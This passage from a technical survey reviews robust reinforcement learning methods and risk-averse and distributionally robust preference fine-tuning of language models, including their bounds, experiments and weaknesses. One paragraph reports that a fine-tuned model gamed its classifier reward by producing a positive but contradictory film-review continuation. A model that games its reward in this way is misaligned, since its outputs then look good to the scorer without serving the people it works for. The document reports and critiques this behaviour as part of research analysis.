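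*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Panaganti and Kalathil with the first bounds for all three sets. But they themselves cite an earlier KL bound by Zhou and colleagues, which included the exponential term in a constant, and similar concurrent results by Yang and colleagues. They could not say whether robust learning needs the extra factors of S and 1/(1 − γ) in the total variation bound. *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later reached the ordinary rate for sufficiently small sets, so in at least some cases the extra data requirement came from the method of proof.

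Panaganti and Kalathil also proved that robust training is sometimes necessary. They constructed a problem with two possible models in which the best policy for the simulator can do about as badly, in the worst case, as an arbitrary policy. The theorem does not establish how common such problems are.

Both of their test tasks were small simulations. In the first, a gambler bets on coin flips until the balance reaches $100 or zero. The algorithm trained with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and with a chi-square radius of 0.2, the adversary could lower that chance to about 38 per cent. When the coin was made less likely to land heads, the ordinary policy's success rate fell steeply, and the robust policy won more often than the ordinary one. In the second task, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid of ice with holes in it. The agent moved in the intended direction 40 per cent of the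 time during training but only 20 per cent of the time in the test, where some of its actions were also random. The robust policy again did consistently better.

### Learning from recorded data

REVI stores a value for every state, which is impossible for most robots, and it needs a simulator that can start from any state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which removes both requirements by training neural networks on a fixed set of recorded transitions. Kalathil was a co-author, as was Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Google Research.

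All the recordings come from one model, while the robust update needs the worst case over many models that nobody has sampled. The authors solved this with a dual reformulation, which turns the search for the worst model into a search for a single number η:

robust value = max over η of [ (1 − ρ)η − average of max(0, η − V(s′)) ]

Here ρ is the total variation radius, and the average is only over next states from the original model. In the example with the state worth 10, ρ is 0.1. Setting η to 10 gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, the same robust value as before. Other choices give less, such as 4 when η is 5 and 7.8 when η is 12.

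This version of the formula requires a "fail-state" that gives no reward and that the agent cannot leave under any model in the set, such as a robot having fallen and being unable to get up, so the lowest possible value is known to be zero. RFQI trains one network to predict the best η for each state and action. It then trains a second network to predict the reward plus the discounted robust value, and repeats both steps.

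The paper's theorem bounds how far the resulting policy falls short of the best robust one. The part of the bound that depends on the data is proportional to

1/(ρ(1 − γ)³) × √(C/N)

where N is the number of recorded transitions, so four times as much data halves it. C measures how well the recordings cover the situations that any policy could reach in the original model. It is finite only if they leave none out, a demanding condition for logs from a single cautious operator. The bound also grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, although the problem then turns into ordinary RL, so it says little about very small uncertainty sets.

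The experiments tested RFQI in three standard simulations: Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner. Training used recordings from the normal simulator, and testing altered its physics or disturbed the actions. The main comparison was with FQI, the same method without the robust update. The scores below are approximate rewards per episode.

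| Task and change | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 40% chance of a disturbed action | – | 75% above FQI |
| Hopper, foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, joint stiffness changed by over 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

RFQI did no better than FQI when the researchers changed Hopper's thigh stiffness or motor range, or Half-Cheetah's joint damping or friction. They suggest that the recordings contained too little information about the effects of those parameters. In Cartpole, a "soft-robust" method matched RFQI, but it had to gather data from several altered simulators.

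The dual formula suggests another possible reason for the gains. When an action has only one possible result, the best η is the value of that result, and the robust value is (1 − ρ)V(s′). The robust update then becomes an ordinary update with a smaller discount factor. This case is relevant because the physics in all three simulators is deterministic. For Hopper, where ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the exact update has a discount factor of 0.495, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its size. The trained networks only approximate this update, but some of the improvement may come from planning less far ahead. A comparison with FQI at a lower discount factor would help settle this, but the authors used 0.99 for both methods.

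### Adapting to the real system

A robust policy stays the same across different systems. On adaptability, Kalathil's workshop slides also call for algorithms that use historical operating data. *Enhanced Meta Reinforcement Learning using Demonstrations in Sparse Reward Environments* (Rengarajan, Chaudhary and colleagues, including Kalathil and Shakkottai, 2022) combines adaptability with the use of past data.

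Meta-reinforcement learning trains on a family of related tasks to find a starting policy, the meta-policy, that needs only one or a few updates to do well on a new task. This is difficult when rewards are sparse. If a robot gets a reward only near its goal, an untrained robot gets none and has no signal to learn from. Imitating a demonstration guides it, but imitation alone cannot make it better than a poor demonstrator.

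The group's algorithm, EMRLD, runs the meta-policy on each training task and adjusts it with one update that combines the rewards with imitation of a demonstration. It then runs the adjusted policy and uses only the rewards from that run to improve the meta-policy. A variant, EMRLD-WS, first takes an extra imitation step so that the initial run produces more useful data.

In one simulation, an agent had to reach goals on a semicircle of radius 2 and received rewards only within 0.2 of the goal. It trained on 12 goals, with one demonstration for each, and was tested on new ones. In one version the demonstrations ended before the rewarded area, so imitation alone could not succeed. EMRLD still outperformed a standard method that learns from rewards alone, a pure imitation method and a hybrid that imitates only when it updates the meta-policy. It also outperformed them in simulations of a two-wheeled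 robot and of Half-Cheetah.

The researchers then tested the method on a physical TurtleBot, a small two-wheeled robot. They trained the meta-policy in simulation on nine tasks, each with a different sideways drift. On the real robot, they added a constant turning bias, which they did not supply to the algorithm. The meta-policy drove the robot for five runs, and the algorithm updated the meta-policy once using those runs and one simulated demonstration. Both versions of EMRLD then reached the goal, while the policy trained on rewards alone took a longer route and missed it.

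This is direct evidence of transfer from a simulator to a real robot, but it covers only one goal and one bias that the experimenters chose. The method also requires a demonstration for every task, a limitation Rengarajan and colleagues acknowledge. To simulate a demonstration for a new fault, engineers would need some idea of what the fault is. The robot also has to make its first runs with a policy that has not yet adapted. This is harmless for a TurtleBot, but on a power grid those runs would need safety limits like those OptPess-LP and DOPE enforce.

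### The price of robustness and the size of the set

Worst-case training may reduce performance under normal conditions. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes many robust methods as "trading nominal performance for conservative guarantees". The robust battery controller makes this trade when it gives up 55 cents. In a physical example from the economics survey, simulated walkers that train against a disruptive opponent learn gaits with a lower centre of gravity.

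The RFQI experiments show little sign of such a loss. With Hopper's damping changed by 30 per cent, RFQI scored almost as high as in the normal simulator. TD3, an ordinary algorithm, also did well close to normal settings, but it collected its own data during training, so the comparison does not isolate any loss due to robustness.

In October 2026, Chen, Hu and colleagues published a broader test in *RobustRLlib*, comparing 14 robust algorithms, including RFQI, with six standard ones under 220 kinds of disturbance in simulation. The robust group scored higher on average at all four levels of severity, which is evidence against the idea that robustness usually greatly reduces performance when conditions are nearly normal. But its lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, where robustness should matter most. The averages also partly reflect the strength of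 the standard algorithms that the robust ones build on.

Methods that learn from recordings, as RFQI does, fared less well, and most performed much like their non-robust counterparts. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets cover too few of the tested conditions, and Panaganti and colleagues had explained their own failures in a similar way. The type of error a method targets did not reliably predict where it did best. When the physics changed, the leading algorithm used domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many simulators with different masses, frictions and other settings. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls this the dominant remedy for the simulation-to-reality gap.

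The objection about the size of the set is harder to answer. Panaganti and Kalathil tried 16 radii on the ice task and judged them by their success in the altered test environment. The best was 1.2, although total variation as the paper defines it cannot exceed 1. The code may have left out the definition's factor of one half, in which case the radius was 0.6. For RFQI, the authors searched from 0.2 to 0.6 and chose 0.5 for Cartpole and Hopper but 0.3 for Half-Cheetah. Such a search is easy when researchers can create the altered systems themselves. Neither paper tested a robust policy on a physical robot, where trying a wrong radius could damage the machine.

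Later work has relaxed other assumptions but still requires this choice. In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) developed an algorithm that learns by acting in a single unknown training environment and does not need samples from every state. The algorithm is distributionally robust, meaning that it optimises for the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, so the designer still has to specify the set. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sizes its sets to cover a chosen share of the plausible values of each action. A share is easier to interpret than a radius, but these sets describe uncertainty about action values and do not directly measure the gap between a simulator and the real system.

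Data from the real system can narrow the gap between it and the simulator. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a method that fits the range of simulator settings to this data before training, so engineers do not have to guess it. The fitted range can still miss conditions absent from the data, such as a rare fault or the first snow of the year.

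## Risk and robustness in training language models

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model's state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the same text with that token added. This simplifies the problem, because the transitions are known exactly and there are no simulator errors. The reward is unknown because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate it from human judgements.

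### Learning from human preferences

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a reference model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good text. The model writes two responses to each prompt and a person picks the better one. A separate reward model then learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

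Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A response that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, an RL algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise the average score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty makes the model less likely to produce strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

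Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Developers can therefore work backwards from the probabilities to the rewards. Substituting these into the formula for human choices gives a loss that they can minimise directly:

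loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, π the model being trained, π_ref the reference model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, making the preferred response ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely lowers the loss to 0.49.

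RLHF and DPO both optimise an average. In RLHF, many good responses can outweigh a rare terrible one, and in DPO, the majority's choices can outweigh a minority's. Kalathil and his co-authors have written a paper on each problem.

### Training on the worst outputs

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, replace the average with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases:

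CVaR_α(R) = average of R, given that R ≤ q_α

R is the score of an output, and q_α is the threshold for the lowest fraction α of scores. Suppose policy A has ten equally likely outputs, nine scoring 1 and one scoring −9, while policy B always scores −0.1. Ordinary training favours A because its mean score is 0, compared with −0.1 for B. CVaR with α = 0.2 favours B because the worst fifth of scores averages −4 for A and −0.1 for B.

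CVaR is closely related to the robust methods for simulators. It equals the lowest average that an adversary can reach by raising the probability of any output to at most 1/α times its original value. In the example, α is 0.2, so the adversary can raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.5. It puts half the probability on the −9 and half on a 1, so the average is again −4. The robust value in RFQI is 1 − ρ times the CVaR at level 1 − ρ.

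The group's earlier safety algorithms limited expected cost. Chaudhary and colleagues reject that approach for language models because good outputs can offset harmful ones. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The current model completes each prompt in a batch, usually of 128.
2. A fixed reward model scores the completions.
3. The algorithm keeps the lowest-scoring completions and discards the rest.
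4. A standard RL algorithm, proximal policy optimization, updates the model using the completions that remain.

For the first 30 rounds, the algorithm keeps every completion so that the model can learn from successes. The share it keeps then falls steadily, to 40 per cent in a film-review task and 20 per cent in a task with Wikipedia comments. The share in the film-review task reaches 40 per cent only in round 185 of 194, so most of the training is less risk-averse than the stated level.

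The researchers tested GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. One task was to continue a film review in a positive tone. The others were to continue Wikipedia discussion comments and web text without toxicity. Automatic classifiers scored the results, and higher scores are better. The "hardest prompts" in the table are those that the classifiers scored as most negative or toxic.

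| Model and task | All prompts, RLHF | All prompts, risk-averse | Hardest prompts, RLHF | Hardest prompts, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | – | – | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia comments | – | – | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, web text | 4.29 | 4.58 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | 1.01 | 1.24 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The GPT-2 scores for the hardest prompts are averages over three training runs, and the other scores come from single runs. The gains on the two toxicity tasks are several times larger than the variation between runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain because the risk-averse scores had a standard deviation of 0.51.

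These scores are averages over difficult prompts, so they can hide a rare bad completion. They measure how well the model handles hostile or negative text, which is related to, but different from, how bad the worst fraction of its outputs is.

The risk-averse models' higher average reward across all prompts is also surprising, because standard RLHF maximises that average minus the penalty. Either the standard runs had not finished improving, or the risk-averse models had moved further from the reference model. The second explanation fits a rise of 4 to 7 per cent in perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a fixed set of sample texts. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the rise to more aggressive changes by the risk-averse model.

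The classifiers that scored the tests also supplied the rewards during training, so a model could do well by learning to write text that they score highly. One test prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and ended with "The acting". The risk-averse model continued, "was fantastic and I loved." This continuation contradicts the rest of the review, but the classifier scored it much higher than the standard model's. Perplexity would not reveal the problem because it does not depend on the text the model generates.

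### Choosing the risk level

Liu, Wu and colleagues at Tulane University (2026) object in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that this method fixes one risk level before training, although a medical adviser and a creative-writing assistant need different degrees of caution. The choice of level can change which policy ranks higher. If policy B always scored −2, it would still beat A on the worst fifth of outputs, where A averages −4, but A would win on the worst half, where it averages −1.

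Their alternative is a single model that takes the risk level as an input. A small network turns the level into weights for mixing five sets of extra parameters, which add about 1 per cent to the model's size. They compared it with separate models trained at fixed risk levels using Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table gives CVaR scores (higher is better) for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, on a test of harmful responses.

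| Training level | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Fixed at the level tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training at 90 per cent is close to ordinary RLHF, so the first two rows are independent evidence that training on a model's worst outputs improves those outputs. They also show that too lax a level hurts results far more than too strict a one. On this test, a developer who simply chose 10 per cent would lose very little. The argument for looser levels is that excessive caution makes a model less helpful or less varied, but these scores measure neither helpfulness nor variety.

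Liu and colleagues also used a learned threshold instead of selecting the lowest-scoring completions. This did better in most cases at fixed levels, which suggests that the original training procedure can be improved without changing its objective. They acknowledge that someone must still choose the level for an adjustable model, and that there is no generally accepted way to do so.

### When users differ from the people who gave the data

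*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem. Its co-authors include Kalathil, Panaganti and Rahul Jain, who was Kalathil's doctoral adviser. Kalathil's CAREER award for research on control helped fund both this paper and the one on risk.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the people who compared responses preferred short answers and 10 per cent preferred detailed ones. DPO then gives the second group a tenth of the weight. If the eventual users are evenly split, the model may serve half of them badly. Xu and colleagues call this a preference shift and guard against it by solving

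minimise over θ of [ max over P in U of the average DPO loss under P ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and U is an uncertainty set of distributions close to the training data. A large enough set includes the even split.

The paper's method has two versions, which differ in how they measure closeness. KLDPO uses KL divergence, so its adversary can only change the weights of recorded comparisons. If nobody in the data preferred detailed answers, no reweighting can represent users who do. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Its adversary can therefore also introduce comparisons that resemble the recorded ones but are not in the data.

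The theoretical guarantee covers log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of known features, apart from a normalising term. For WDPO, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ_n − θ*‖² ≤ √( 8K² log(2/δ) / (γ²λ²n) )

Here θ_n is the result from n comparisons and θ* is the robust optimum. λ measures how well every distribution in the set covers the features, while K and γ depend on β and on B, the maximum size of the parameters. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. The bound for KLDPO shrinks at the same rate but contains an exponential constant, like the KL bound for REVI.

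The bound is very loose. With β and λ both at 0.1, B at 1 and δ at 5 per cent, it guarantees an error below 0.1 only after about four trillion comparisons. It also covers only how close training comes to the robust optimum, not how satisfied any new group of users would be.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in Xu and colleagues' proof. Xu and colleagues bound the sampling error for one fixed set of parameters, then apply the bound to parameters that training chose using the same data, which requires a bound that holds for all parameters at once. Sahu and Wells give such a bound for their own method and prove that the method's error halves with only four times as much data. They say the same approach gives this faster rate for WDPO and KLDPO, though elsewhere in the paper they say this depends on checking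 further assumptions. Xu and colleagues' slower rate may therefore come from their method of proof, as at least some of the extra data requirement in robust RL did.

### Making the robust loss trainable

The worst distribution changes whenever the model changes, and developers have no samples from it. Xu and colleagues therefore use approximations. For WDPO, they add a penalty to the DPO loss that grows with how sharply the loss responds to small changes in the training examples. For KLDPO, they give each comparison a weight proportional to

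exp(loss / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the adversary stronger. With τ at 0.1, a comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets 1.6 times the weight. With τ at 0.005, a setting that the researchers used for their larger models, it gets about 22,000 times the weight. Unless the losses are almost equal, such training depends on a few comparisons that the model gets most wrong.

Those comparisons may be mislabelled. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, had earlier developed Dr. DPO to cope with incorrect labels. They also describe their method as distributionally robust, but it does the opposite, giving less weight to comparisons with higher loss. Each weight is proportional to exp(−loss / β′), so when β′ is 0.5, a comparison whose loss is 1 higher than another's gets 14 per cent of the other's weight.

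KLDPO treats a surprising choice as a possible sign of users underrepresented in the data, whereas Dr. DPO treats it as a probable error. Developers cannot distinguish these cases from the loss alone, so they need other evidence, such as whether the same people repeatedly make similar choices.

### Tests with simulated preferences

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then tested it with preferences that increasingly favoured anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the preferences moved away from it, while WDPO and KLDPO remained stable. In a second experiment, they trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tested it on five measures of quality. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

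The third experiment used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model generated ten responses, and an automatic reward model picked the best and worst to form a training pair. The researchers then ran six standard benchmarks. The table gives scores out of 100 on four of them. Where there were two KLDPO settings, it uses the one that scored better on instruction following.

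| Model and method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 48 | 8 | 35 | 17 |
| 1B, WDPO | 52 | 9 | 34 | 19 |
| 1B, KLDPO | 56 | 8 | 32 | 18 |
| 3B, DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, WDPO | 62 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, KLDPO | 74 | 19 | 35 | 32 |
| 8B, DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 33 |
| 8B, KLDPO | 75 | 22 | 36 | 37 |

On the other two benchmarks, the methods differed by no more than two points. KLDPO's gains in instruction following are large, but it lost eight points in multistep reasoning on the 8B model. After DPO, the 8B model scored lower in mathematics than the 1B and 3B models, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had damaged it. KLDPO may therefore have preserved existing abilities rather than added new ones. The comparison omits the models' scores before fine-tuning, which would show how much of the gain this explains.

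These benchmarks also have little to do with differences between groups of people. The first two experiments test preference shift, but with simulated preferences. None of the three trains a model on one human population's choices and tests it on another's.

Sahu and Wells repeated the first two experiments to compare WDPO and KLDPO with their own method, DRO-REBEL. DPO and its robust versions learn from a fixed dataset, while DRO-REBEL works online. In each round, the current model generates new pairs of responses and a reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the current model's probabilities to reflect how much better one response is than the other, and guards against the worst distribution near the new data.

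In the emotion test, Sahu and Wells found that WDPO and KLDPO improved only modestly on DPO. Their own DRO-REBEL versions did better, and the one that uses chi-square distance was the most stable. In the second experiment, they reported further gains on qualities not used in training. However, DRO-REBEL needs a reward model that can score new responses throughout training, whereas DPO needs only the recorded choices. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the robust objective and how much from fresh data.

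### Small models and rare failures

The largest models in the group's two papers have 6 and 8 billion parameters, and limited computing power restricted both experiments. The researchers trained GPT-J on 70 per cent of the data in batches of eight, and tested only KLDPO on the 8B Llama model. Today's leading models are much larger and go through more stages of training. The results show that the methods can work on small models with automatic scores, but they are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

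Selecting low scores or reweighting losses adds little computation, so a model's size need not rule out either method. The greater difficulty for risk-averse training is that better models fail less often, which leaves fewer failures to learn from. The film-review runs with GPT-2 generated about 25,000 completions. If one completion in a million were disastrous, a run of that length would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of producing any. The worst 40 per cent of each batch would be almost entirely mediocre text, and the model would learn nothing about the disastrous completions.

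Chaudhary and colleagues adapted CeSoR, a risk-averse RL method. They kept its gradual schedule but not the component that deliberately samples more of the difficult conditions. For a model that seldom fails, developers would need something similar to that component, such as prompts that testers write to provoke failures.
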